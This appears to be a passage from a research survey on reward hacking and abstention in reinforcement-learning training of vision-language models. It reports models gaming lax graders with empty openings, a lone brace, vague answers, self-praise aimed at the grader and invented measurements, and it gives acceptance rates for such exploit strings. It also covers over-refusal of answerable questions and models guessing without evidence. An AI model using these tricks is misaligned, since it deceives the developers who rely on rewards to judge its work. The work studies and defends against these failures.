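A model that is right 40% of the time would earn only 0.40 by answering honestly, even if the grader never made a mistake on ordinary answers. If the model always writes the phrase instead, its reward rises to 0.60 and its accuracy falls to zero.

The condition that $f+n$ must stay below 1 does not rule this out. After the switch, every wrong answer is the phrase, so $f$ is 0.6 and $f+n$ is 0.8. A right answer would still earn more than the phrase, 0.8 against 0.6. But the model can't produce right answers at will. It can only become more likely to attempt the question or to write the phrase, and attempts at hard questions are often wrong.

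A test of the grader before training can easily miss the problem. If the phrase makes up 1% of the wrong answers at first, it raises the measured false-positive rate only from 10% to 10.5%.

When the grader accepts the phrase, the phrase also gets a larger advantage within its group if the question is hard. If the grader rejects all seven honest answers and accepts the phrase, the phrase gets an advantage of +2.65. If the grader accepts six of the seven honest answers and the phrase, the phrase gets only +0.38. If it accepts the same six but rejects the phrase, the phrase gets −1.73.

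Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled test by Egashira and colleagues, who built such faults into a grader for arithmetic. When the grader accepted any response containing the word "python", the share of problems the model solved fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. When it accepted any response that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because solving the problems earned more reward.

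### Two cases from vision-language training

In pilot experiments for *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking*, the GLM-V Team saw a model exploit a lax grader. After more than 500 training iterations, the model answered a counting question with "a correct number between 0 and 10" and a question about relativity with "a velocity very close to the speed of light". Some language-model graders accepted these answers. Neither answer contradicts the reference, so a grader that looks for contradictions can reward the model for a counting question even though it counted nothing.

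Another experiment by the team showed that one weak grader can damage training in other domains. The grader for science and mathematics was carefully tuned, but the one for questions about several images was not. The model found shortcuts that repeatedly exploited the weaker grader. After step 150, the reward for science and mathematics stopped growing, and scores on three benchmarks in those subjects dropped sharply.

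Sarch and colleagues found a different exploit in preliminary runs of Vero, where a language model graded the open-ended answers. Responses began to include praise of their own quality, such as "exhaustively documents every distinguishable visual element" and "satisfies all requirements". Such praise can raise the score without helping the user.

The responses also contained invented details. Descriptions of screenshots gave a 15-pixel gap between two input fields, exact colour codes for the two ends of a gradient, and a font size of 14 pixels. Nobody can reliably read such values off a screenshot, so these are hallucinations. The reward encouraged them because exact measurements make a description look thorough, and the grader can't check them without the image. A reference caption is unlikely to mention the gap between the input fields, let alone contradict the stated size.

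The remedy was to give the grader stricter instructions. An answer now gets the lowest score, 1 out of 10, if it contains a note to the grader or a claim that it is correct or complete, however good the rest is. Training converts a score $s$ into a reward of $(s-1)/9$, so a description that would have scored 8, for a reward of 0.78, gets a reward of 0 if it includes such a claim. The instructions also tell the grader to lower the score for padding and inflated phrasing.

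Sarch and colleagues report that the strict instructions were enough to overcome the hacking. The instructions work well against self-praise, which the grader can detect from the text alone. Invented measurements are harder to catch because neither automatic failure condition covers them. The grader can penalize a pixel size as needless detail, but it can't check whether the size is correct without seeing the image.

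### Experiments on multimodal reward hacking

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the largest experiment on this problem in vision-language models in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters on images paired with benign, risky or ambiguous questions. The model should answer benign questions and refuse risky ones. Each model first had supervised training on good answers and refusals, then reinforcement learning with GRPO and one of three rewards.

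The first reward, R1, is "outcome-only" in their terms, but it is not a correctness reward. It uses neither the image nor a reference answer. A program looks for phrases such as "I cannot" and gives points according to the type of question:

| Question | Refusal | Any other response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

A completely false answer to a benign question therefore scores as much as a true one. The points also favour refusal when the model is unsure whether a question is risky. If a question is risky with probability $r$ and otherwise benign, refusing scores $4.5r-1.5$ on average and answering scores $1.5-4.5r$, so refusing is better when $r$ exceeds one third. In the training set without ambiguous questions, 36% are risky. Refusing everything would score slightly more than answering everything, although refusing only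 the risky questions would score the most.

R2 takes the reference response into account, and R3 adds a check of visual evidence:

$$R_1=b_1+s$$

$$R_2=0.5\,b_2+3\sqrt{c}+s$$

$$R_3=R_2+0.75\sqrt{m}-1.6\,u$$

- $b_1$ is the number of points from the table. $b_2$ is a similar score with smaller values, in which refusing an ambiguous question earns −0.2 instead of +2.0.
- $c$ is the share of the reference response's words that also appear in the model's response.
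- $m$ is the share of a prepared list of things in the image that the response mentions.
- $u$ is the share of the response's content words that are neither on that list nor in the reference response.
- $s$ stands for small adjustments for length and repetition. It subtracts 0.01 per word, for example.

When the model refuses a risky question, R3 reduces the two evidence terms to 30% of their size. R2 is closer to a correctness reward, but it counts words rather than comparing meanings. If the reference is "The knife is on the left", the response "The knife is not on the left" gets full coverage.

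To find out how often the models exploited these rewards, Yao and colleagues had a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judge the responses. This model, their "oracle", saw the image, the question, its risk label and the reference response. It labelled a response as hacking if it ignored the question or image, refused without need, or aimed to look safe instead of doing the task. The reward hacking rate is the share of responses with this label:

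$$\text{RHR}=P\big[\text{oracle}(x,y_{\text{RL}})=\text{hacking}\big]$$

Here $x$ is the image and question, and $y_{\text{RL}}$ is the response after reinforcement learning. The newly rewarded failure rate considers only cases in which this response earns more than $y_{\text{SFT}}$, the response of the model that had only supervised training:

$$\text{NRFR}=P\big[\text{oracle}(x,y_{\text{RL}})=\text{hacking}\ \big|\ r(y_{\text{RL}})>r(y_{\text{SFT}})\big]$$

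Suppose that 25 of 100 responses count as hacking, so the RHR is 25%. If 40 of the 100 earn more reward than before, and 16 of those 40 count as hacking, the NRFR is 40%. An NRFR above the RHR means that hacking is more common among the responses whose reward rose than among all responses. This happened with both R1 and R2 at 2 and 32 billion parameters. Yao and colleagues take it as evidence that reinforcement learning creates new failures. The NRFR doesn't quite establish that, because its formula doesn't account for whether the earlier response to the same question was already bad.

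The hacking rates on questions without ambiguity were:

| Parameters | R1 | R2 | R3, keyword check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Using the reference response helped at every model size. A larger model also helped, but R1 was still not a good reward at 32 billion parameters. The oracle scored 54.9% of the 32-billion-parameter model's responses lower than the supervised model's. With R2, the share was 26.4%, and the average score rose slightly. When Yao and colleagues added ambiguous questions to training and testing, the hacking rate of the 2-billion-parameter model rose to 48.1% with R1 and 30.6% with R2.

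### Visual evidence checked by keywords or by a model

R3's hacking rate was higher than R2's at all four sizes, even though R3 was supposed to make the model look at the image. The differences are small, between 2.2 and 3.4 points, or about 7 to 11 responses in a test set of 320. But chance is a less likely explanation because the differences are consistent across sizes. A response can earn the evidence points by listing objects without using them to answer the question.

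For charts, Yao and colleagues replaced the keyword terms with a judgement by a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-235B, on whether the image supported the response's claims. The hacking rate fell to 8.5%, from 10.0% with R2. They conclude that evidence rewards help only if the check is reliable.

This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect, because the task changed along with the check. On charts, Qwen3-VL-235B also provided the training reward and was used to measure the hacking. A response that exploits a weakness in that model could earn a higher reward without being labeled as hacking, so the improvement needs confirmation from an independent grader.

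### GRPO, RLOO and DAPO under an extreme reward

Yao and colleagues stress-tested the algorithms with a reward that had an obvious loophole and ignored both the image and the question. The exact sentence "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request" earned +5, a response with only "sorry" or "cannot" earned +1, and any other response got −1, minus a deduction for length.

GRPO's hacking rate stayed between 48% and 53% at 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. RLOO had the highest rates overall, at 67% to 68%. DAPO's rate fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 48.5% at 4 billion and 45.5% at 8 billion, where it was the lowest of the three. GRPO is therefore the safest choice if the model's size is unknown.

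Yao and colleagues suggest that GRPO weakens extreme rewards by dividing by the standard deviation. If one response in a group of eight earns +5 and the others get −1, its advantage is +6 with RLOO but only +2.65 with GRPO. With an ordinary correctness reward of 1 or 0, a single rewarded response has an advantage of +1 with RLOO and still +2.65 with GRPO, so the ranking of the algorithms may not carry over to such rewards. The explanation also doesn't account for DAPO's poor result at 2 billion parameters, because DAPO calculates advantages the same way as GRPO.

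All of these models and the oracle that judged them belong to one family. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one family, that they used a model instead of human judges, and that the rates may reflect the oracle's biases. Most of the results concern refusals, not false statements about images. The results show how imperfect rewards distort a vision-language model's behaviour, but the hacking rate does not measure how often the model hallucinates.

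### Graders that accept empty answers

Exploits can be much cruder than giving a vague number. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found one when a training run collapsed. The model's responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, and many were only an opening such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The grader, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, accepted them even though it was given the reference answer.

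They then tested ten such responses, including a blank space and single punctuation marks, on many graders and five sets of text questions. These are the shares of questions on which a grader accepted two of the responses, for a set covering many subjects:

| Grader | ":" | "Thought process:" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 77.2% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 49.2% | 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 15.7% | 11.7% |
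| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 28.9% |
| o1 | 0.4% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.0% | 0.5% |

Neither size nor special training as a grader guarantees that a model is hard to fool. The larger Qwen model was easier to fool than the smaller one, and General-Verifier, which was built for grading, accepted a blank space as an answer on 66.8% of the questions in a mathematics benchmark.

These graders are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have fewer of the known weaknesses. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as a grader on 471 mathematics problems. It accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer on 3.2% of them, but accepted a single opening brace, "{", on 84.7%. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of the 14 test strings on at most 1.5% of the problems. Such tests cover only known strings, and a model may find others during training.

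A more accurate grader can be easier to exploit. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, fine-tuned a small language model to compare mathematical answers. Fine-tuning raised its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62 on answers that a rule-based grader had rejected. When each version was used as part of the reward, the model being trained learned to exploit the fine-tuned grader but not the original. Lyu and colleagues later gave both graders "{" as the answer, and the fine-tuned grader accepted it on 63% of problems and the original on 13%. Few ordinary test answers are a lone brace, so accuracy on them is a poor measure of this weakness.

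### Which loophole a model finds first

A loophole has no effect until the model happens to use it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply how often the model produces a pattern by how often the grader accepts it, and call the product the pattern's exposure. In a training step with 256 responses, a phrase that appears in 4% of them and is accepted 60% of the time is rewarded about 6.1 times. A phrase that appears in 1% and is accepted 90% of the time is rewarded about 2.3 times. The first phrase should become common sooner, even though the grader accepts it less often.

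They tested this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with seven different graders. The model exploited a pattern in 12 of 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure, but in only six was it also the one with the highest acceptance rate. The model exploited patterns only on hard problems, as the advantage calculation suggests. An accepted exploit got about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones.

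Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the untouched model contained such a pattern, and the model exploited none of them within 300 training steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore had to plant the patterns first, using a short round of supervised training. As a result, the runs show which of several available exploits becomes dominant, but not how often exploitation would arise without planting. The runs also used only one small text model, and longer or more varied training might produce exploits that did not appear in 300 steps.

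The way a model exploits the grader can also change during training. In some runs, a second pattern replaced the first because the grader accepted it more often. A developer who checks the grader only before training can miss this change.

### Stricter instructions and sturdier graders

Vero's instructions name a known exploit and remove its benefit. This is easy to do, but another exploit can take its place. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the winning pattern by rule in two of their runs, the model switched to another one, and the rule delayed the exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps. More general changes to the prompt have mixed results. Zhao and colleagues found that leaving the question out of the grader's prompt helped substantially. Having the grader reason step by step, or taking a majority vote over several of its judgements, did not reliably help and sometimes made things worse.

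Retraining the grader worked better. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled them as wrong. They then fine-tuned two graders on these and 160,000 ordinary grading examples. Both graders accepted almost none of the ten test responses, which were not in the training data. The smaller one also agreed closely with human graders on ordinary answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The method targets empty openings, so it may not help against a plausible falsehood like Vero's pixel sizes.

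Another option is a grader trained to give a verdict without first writing out its reasoning. Huang and colleagues found such graders much harder to fool and saw no hacking when they used one in training. Lyu and colleagues tested one such grader, xVerify-0.5B-I. It accepted each planted string on at most 0.4% of problems, and no model exploited it during training.

### Rules before a model

Huang and colleagues found that over 99% of the mathematical answers that three common rule-based graders accepted were right, but that the graders rejected about 14% of right answers on average. Having a language model recheck the rejected answers raised the trained model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3.

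The fallback grader can still be exploited, however, because answers such as a lone brace or "a correct number between 0 and 10" go straight to it. The hacked grader in Huang and colleagues' work was also a fallback, used behind rules. The model trained with it peaked at only 55.6, losing most of the gain.

For questions with short answers, checking the answer's type can prevent this exploit. If a counting question accepts only a whole number, a program can reject a vague phrase before any language model grades it. The language model fallback is then reserved for names and other answers with many valid wordings, where it is most useful. Rule-based checks also need testing, since Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that found a checker accepting answers off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more.

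### Detecting exploitation during training

A rising reward can mean that answers are improving or that the model is exploiting the grader, so the reward should be checked against a measure outside the training loop. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the same responses as the training grader. For the grader that was hacked, the two scores diverged at around step 450. When Yao and colleagues rewarded only format in a chart experiment, the reward grew 4.7-fold but accuracy grew only 1.1-fold.

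A held-out grader, which plays no part in training, provides this comparison for open-ended answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 and counts a criterion as met only if all three agree that it is. The panel applies the same criteria to the same responses as the training grader, so any gap between the scores comes from the graders. Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report a finding that nine frontier models used as graders provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

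For visual facts, developers can make a cheaper comparison by measuring accuracy on held-out images whose short answers a strict rule can check. They need to repeat it during training, because graders can get worse as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi describe a grader without reference answers that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

Reading sampled responses can reveal reward hacking that scores don't show. A sudden fall in response length, like the one Zhao and colleagues saw, is a good reason to read them, starting with high-reward responses to hard questions. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in a grader to study how hacking develops, and automates part of the reading with a system that searches training responses for signs of it. A reader can spot a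 lone brace or a line of self-praise from the text alone, but also needs the image to catch an invented 15-pixel gap.

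## Penalties for wrong answers and credit for abstaining

Even a perfectly accurate grader can encourage hallucination if its only rewards are 1 and 0. Suppose the photograph of the bus stop is so dark that the model gives "black" a 40% chance of being the umbrella's colour. Answering "black" earns 0.4 on average. Answering "I cannot tell" always earns 0 because it never matches the reference answer, so even a wild guess does at least as well.

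Kalai and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best response when a grader marks answers only as right or wrong, whatever probability the model assigns to each possible answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. Their argument is about benchmarks, but it also applies to training because a correctness reward has the same form.

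With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, GRPO can make abstaining less likely but never more likely. If two of eight responses name the right colour, "I cannot tell" gets an advantage of −0.58, the same as a wrong colour. If no response is right, every advantage is zero. *TruthRL* (2025) reports that this kind of reward reduced abstention in text models to almost nothing.

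Some current vision-language models guess when they lack evidence. In *Seeking in Space* (2026), a benchmark in which models explore a space and then answer questions about it, Claude Opus noted in 37.4% of its episodes that it had never seen an object and then answered anyway. One of its notes was "table never seen, so Q2 and Q3 are guesses". It declined no questions and got the highest score for active exploration. GPT-6.1 Terra, by contrast, declined 84.1% of the unanswerable questions.

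Models can often recognize an unanswerable question when asked, but otherwise they usually try to answer it. He and Chen (2026) tested this in *From Knowing to Abstaining* with questions about ordinary photographs, where half the questions were unanswerable. Given only the image and the question, three closed models abstained on 16.3% of the unanswerable questions. When asked whether each question was answerable, they recognized 94.9% of the unanswerable ones. Eight open models abstained on 11.4% and recognized 78.0%. He and Chen suspect the gap arises because training mostly rewards producing an answer, but they did not test this.

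### The confidence threshold

To make abstaining worthwhile, a wrong answer has to earn less than no answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns $-c$. An answer that is right with probability $p$ then earns on average

$$p-c\,(1-p)$$

This is above zero only if

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

With $c$ = 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% confident. With $c$ = 3, the threshold is 75%.

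| Penalty $c$ | Threshold | Average reward at 40% confidence | At 60% | At 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.4 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −5.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Kalai and colleagues start from the threshold $t$ and set the penalty at $t/(1-t)$. (Their text gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but the formula gives 3.) They propose stating the threshold and the penalty in the question, because the right level of caution depends on them and a model can't otherwise infer it. A single model could then require more confidence to answer questions about medical images than about holiday photographs.

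Credit for abstaining has the same effect as penalizing wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1, abstaining 0.5 and a wrong answer 0, the confidence threshold for answering is again 50%. GRPO computes the same advantages as with a penalty of $c$ = 1, because the two sets of rewards differ only by a shift and a rescaling. In experiments with text models, *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that the size of this credit controlled the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers.

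### When the penalty cancels

As with DAPO's reward of −1, a penalty does nothing in ordinary GRPO if every response is either right or wrong. The algebra behind DAPO-V shows why. DAPO-V is a variant of DAPO that Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) introduce in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* to penalize some errors more than others. For one question, its reward has the form

$$R=C-k\,(1-C)$$

where $C$ is 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, and $k$ is the penalty. If $\bar C$ is the share of right responses in the group, the average reward is $\bar C-k(1-\bar C)$. Subtracting it gives

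$$R-\bar R=(1+k)(C-\bar C)$$

The penalty has become a factor of $1+k$. The standard deviation of the rewards contains the same factor, so dividing by it leaves

$$\frac{R-\bar R}{s_R}=\frac{(1+k)(C-\bar C)}{(1+k)\,s_C}=\frac{C-\bar C}{s_C}$$

where $s_R$ and $s_C$ are the standard deviations of $R$ and $C$ in the group. With two right responses out of eight and a penalty of 3, the mean reward is −2 and the standard deviation is 1.73. The advantages are +1.73 and −0.58, exactly as they were without a penalty. A penalty of 100 would give the same result.

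Pang and colleagues therefore leave out the division. The penalty then still has an effect, but it multiplies the advantages of right and wrong responses by the same factor. This gives the question more weight in the update without making the model more cautious.

For caution, the group needs a third outcome. Suppose two of eight responses are right, three are wrong and three abstain:

| Penalty $c$ | Advantage if right | If abstaining | If wrong |
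| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 1 | +1.44 | +0.16 | −1.12 |
| 3 | +1.11 | +0.52 | −1.26 |

Abstaining gets a positive advantage whenever the group's average reward is negative, which happens when the share of right answers among the responses that attempt one is below $c/(1+c)$. Here that share is two out of five, or 40%, which is below the thresholds for both penalties. The model doesn't have to state its confidence, because its success rate across the sampled responses is used instead.

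### Collapse into constant abstention

If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the rewards again have just two values, so the size of the penalty cancels out. One abstention alongside seven wrong answers gets +2.65 whether the penalty is 0.01 or 10.

Dividing the advantage by the standard deviation can make a model more cautious than the threshold implies. With a penalty of 0.25, the threshold is 20%, so a model that is right 25% of the time should answer. But in a group with one abstention and seven attempts, all seven attempts are wrong 13% of the time. The abstention's advantage in those cases is large enough to raise its average to +0.22. Without the division, the average would be slightly negative, which is correct because the model should answer.

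*KARL* (2026) describes such a collapse in text models trained with fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The models learned about abstaining mostly from groups that contained only wrong answers and abstentions. Groups that also contain right answers can make abstention less likely, and *TruthRL* reports that abstention in those groups fell during training. But once a model abstains in all eight responses to a question, every advantage is zero, so the reward does nothing to make it answer again. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this problem mathematically and presents it as a caveat to the scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose.

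### Rewarding stated confidence

Another approach is to have the model answer every question and state how confident it is. *VL-Calibration* (2026) describes a reward of this kind for vision-language models, which earlier work had used for text:

$$R=C-(q-C)^2$$

Here $q$ is the stated confidence, between 0 and 1. The squared term is a Brier penalty, a standard measure of how far a forecast is from the outcome. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer receives a reward of 0.99 and a wrong one receives −0.81.

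For the dark umbrella, answering "black" with a stated confidence of 0.9 earns −0.09 on average, while stating the true probability of 0.4 earns +0.16. The model therefore earns the highest average reward by stating its uncertainty accurately, and users can choose the confidence threshold afterwards.

*SAVOR* (2026) used GRPO to train a vision-language model with rewards for accuracy, calibration and abstention. The calibration reward combines a Brier penalty for each response with a bonus for reducing calibration error across the group. Removing either part made the model's stated confidence less reliable but hardly changed its accuracy, so a model can get better at judging its own answers without getting more of them right.

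### Illegible text in documents

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) found that vision-language models abstain when evidence is missing, but try to interpret degraded or contradictory evidence instead of abstaining.

In He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Seeing is Believing?*, this problem takes the form of identity cards, receipts and prescriptions with blurred or covered text. Their dataset, KIE-HVQA, has 2,000 training items and 400 test items. It divides the characters in each answer into three classes, and the model has to treat each class differently:

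- Clear characters: copy them.
- Partly hidden characters that a person could still read: include them, but mark them as damaged.
- Unreadable characters: leave a space.

In one example, the image shows the word "Beautiful" with the "e" partly covered, the "t" and "i" completely hidden, and the other six letters clear. The right output leaves the two hidden letters blank because the image doesn't support them, even though a model that knows English could easily guess the word correctly. Guessing hidden characters in a dosage or an identity number would produce a plausible falsehood.

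The reward is a weighted sum of text-similarity scores for the clear characters, the unclear characters and the final answer. Each score uses the same edit-distance formula as the GLM-V Team's reward for transcribed text. If two letters of "Beautiful" are hidden and the reference has a space for each, writing the full word scores 0.78 on the final answer because two of the nine characters are wrong, while leaving the gaps scores 1. The model can therefore get credit for abstaining on single characters, instead of having to answer or refuse the whole question.

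He and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on written reasoning about damaged text, then trained it with GRPO. Higher scores are better:

| Model or training | Clear characters | Unclear characters | Final answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 22.78 | 36.13 | 31.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.94 | 34.64 | 33.53 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 49.65 | 57.25 | 49.72 |
| GRPO, clear characters only | 50.64 | 44.15 | 53.34 |
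| GRPO, final answer only | 51.06 | 54.06 | 54.24 |
| GRPO, all three parts | 55.45 | 61.34 | 57.35 |

The full method averages 58.05, about 28 points above GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Supervised fine-tuning alone reaches 52.20 and accounts for most of the gain. The size of that gain is uncertain because the published results list identical figures for the small and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen models, including an average of 21.53, so at least one of these rows must be a copying error.

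The comparison of rewards is more informative. Rewarding only clear characters left the score for unclear ones 13 points below the fine-tuned model's, presumably because nothing in that reward discouraged guessing at them. Rewarding only the final answer left it 3 points below. Only the reward that scored unclear characters separately improved on fine-tuning. The score for unclear characters covers both reading blurred letters and leaving out hidden ones, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from abstaining.

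The training did not noticeably harm ordinary text reading. On three parts of the OCRBench benchmark, the trained model scored 180, 179 and 183, compared with 181, 181 and 182 for the original.

### A model that had not learned to refuse

GRPO can only reinforce an abstention that the model already produces. Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026) encountered this limit in *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*. They wanted models to stop recognizing three public figures, including the football manager Alex Ferguson, but still name seven others.

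For photographs of the three, a response lost 0.6 each time it mentioned the forbidden name and gained 0.5 if it contained the word "sorry". Naming someone else carried no penalty. For photographs of the other seven, a response gained 1 for the right name.

Qwen3-VL-4B tended to name the wrong person when it did not recognize a face. It did so confidently in 66.00% of the test responses before training, and GRPO alone lowered this only to 58.33%. In a sample response, the model named the French politician Jean-Marc Ayrault, said this was incorrect, looked at the image again, changed its answer again and wrote "I'm sorry—I made a mistake". The apology earned the credit for refusing, although the model had not refused.

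Jia and colleagues then added a round of supervised training in which some target responses were refusals: "I'm sorry, but I'm unable to identify the person in the image." This round alone left the hallucination rate at 66.67%, and GRPO then lowered it to 1.00%, so the model had to be able to refuse before the reward could make refusals common. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the refusals, because the supervised round also trained the language part of the model, whereas GRPO changed only the vision encoder.

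The smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B did not need such examples. It named a wrong person in only 3.67% of responses before training and in none after GRPO alone. When Jia and colleagues removed the credit for "sorry" from their full two-stage method, this model's hallucination rate rose from 1.34% to 99.67%. The penalty kept the model from giving the forbidden name, but without credit for refusing, the model gave another name instead.

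### Refusing too much

Any threshold makes the model withhold some right answers. With a penalty of 3, a model should withhold answers that are 70% likely to be right. For every ten such questions, the user avoids three wrong answers but loses seven right ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

A high refusal rate doesn't prove that a model knows when it can't see the evidence, because models also refuse when they have good evidence. When He and Chen asked the closed models to judge whether questions were answerable, the models wrongly rejected 31.6% of the answerable ones, compared with the 2.0% they declined without that instruction. *Seeking in Space* found that GLM-4.6V declined about 30% of answerable questions whether or not it had found the evidence, and that two other models declined more often when the evidence was in view.

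Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*. They told three models to refuse if the image lacked evidence, and refusals of unanswerable questions rose by 19 to 45 points. A vaguer instruction to refuse whatever "should not be answered", which didn't mention evidence, raised them by 18 to 41 points. Supervised and preference training raised refusals further, but some responses then combined a refusal with an attempted answer. A grader that checks only for "I cannot tell" would credit these responses as abstentions.

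A model that learns to abstain can lose answers it used to get right. Zhang (2026) counts these losses for Qwen2.5-VL-3B in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*. One existing method made the model abstain correctly on 64.65% of unanswerable questions but lost 62 right answers. Zhang's method leaves the model unchanged and uses a small classifier to replace doubtful answers with "none of the above". It raised correct abstention to 74.05% and lost eight right answers, but it works only for questions that offer that option.

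The reward could also distinguish between reasons for a bad refusal. *HumblePRM* (2026) trains a reward model on 3,000 examples with separate labels for what the vision-language model perceived, how it judged its certainty and how it responded. A model that misread the image then gets different feedback from one that read it correctly but refused unnecessarily. The examples mostly concern safety, where models can also hack the reward by refusing.

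### Errors that people overlook

DAPO-V gives no credit for abstaining. Its grader, Qwen3.5-9B, receives the image and counts an unnecessary refusal as wrong. The method instead treats hallucinations that users are unlikely to notice as more serious errors, on the grounds that they do more harm.

To measure this, Pang and colleagues built ITHV, a dataset of 2,728 items with images. Sixty-five volunteers judged whether claims matched the images, with five people per claim and 20 seconds for each judgment. A false claim counts as an obvious hallucination if at least four of the five judged it correctly. It counts as elusive if at most two did, or if three did but the median time was over 12 seconds. The dataset has 1,114 obvious items, 715 elusive ones and 899 without a hallucination. Those 899 discourage the model from rejecting everything.

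In one photograph of a boat, for example, 80% of the volunteers noticed that the sky was not "clear and cloudless", but only 20% rejected the claim that the boat was wooden.

The full reward for a response to item $i$ is

$$R=C-\frac{\lambda}{p_H}\,(1-a_i)(1-C)$$

where $a_i$ is the share of volunteers who judged the item correctly, $p_H$ is the share of training items with such data and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $\lambda/p_H$ is 0.5, its value at the start of training, a wrong answer about the sky costs 0.1 and one about the boat's material costs 0.4. Because there is no division by the standard deviation, all advantages for the boat question are 1.4 times their usual size, compared with 1.1 times for the sky.

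During training, the program estimates the average error rate, weighted by $1-a_i$, and raises $\lambda$ if the estimate exceeds a fixed budget or lowers $\lambda$ otherwise. The estimate includes the uniform groups that DAPO discards, since leaving them out would distort it.

Accuracy on the test set, in per cent, was:

| Model | Training | All items | Obvious | Elusive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
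| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | none | 57.5 | 50.5 | 27.9 |
| | DAPO | 70.0 | 76.6 | 44.5 |
| | DAPO-V | 72.8 | 77.7 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | none | 66.9 | 66.0 | 37.9 |
| | DAPO | 77.8 | 82.6 | 58.9 |
| | DAPO-V | 78.3 | 82.9 | 64.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | none | 60.7 | 53.4 | 32.7 |
| | DAPO | 77.3 | 80.6 | 56.8 |
| | DAPO-V | 79.0 | 82.0 | 65.1 |

DAPO-V improved accuracy on elusive items by 5.8 to 9.7 points over DAPO, and on obvious items by at most 1.4. The gain comes from the extra weight. When Pang and colleagues removed the weight but still left out the division, accuracy on elusive items was slightly lower than with ordinary DAPO. A fixed weight without the adjustable $\lambda$ also helped, and for the two Qwen models it gave slightly higher overall accuracy than DAPO-V. The same reward improved accuracy on elusive items by 5.2 points with GRPO and 4.1 with PPO.

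On other hallucination benchmarks, DAPO-V's lead over DAPO is small. Higher is better for HallusionBench, and lower is better for CHAIR:

| Model | HallusionBench: none | DAPO | DAPO-V | CHAIR: none | DAPO | DAPO-V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.2 | 67.7 | 68.8 | 36.8 | 34.2 | 33.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.5 | 69.8 | 71.5 | 33.4 | 30.4 | 31.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.0 | 69.3 | 69.5 | 29.6 | 28.8 | 28.2 |

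DAPO-V was also slightly ahead of DAPO on MMMU and on a text-reading benchmark, by at most 1.4 points.

### Whether accuracy training hides errors

Pang and colleagues argue that training for accuracy alone can leave errors that are harder to notice. The test results support a mild version of this claim. The table below shows what share of each model's original errors the training removed:

| Model | DAPO: obvious | DAPO: elusive | DAPO-V: obvious | DAPO-V: elusive |
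| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 53% | 23% | 55% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49% | 34% | 50% | 43% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 58% | 36% | 61% | 48% |

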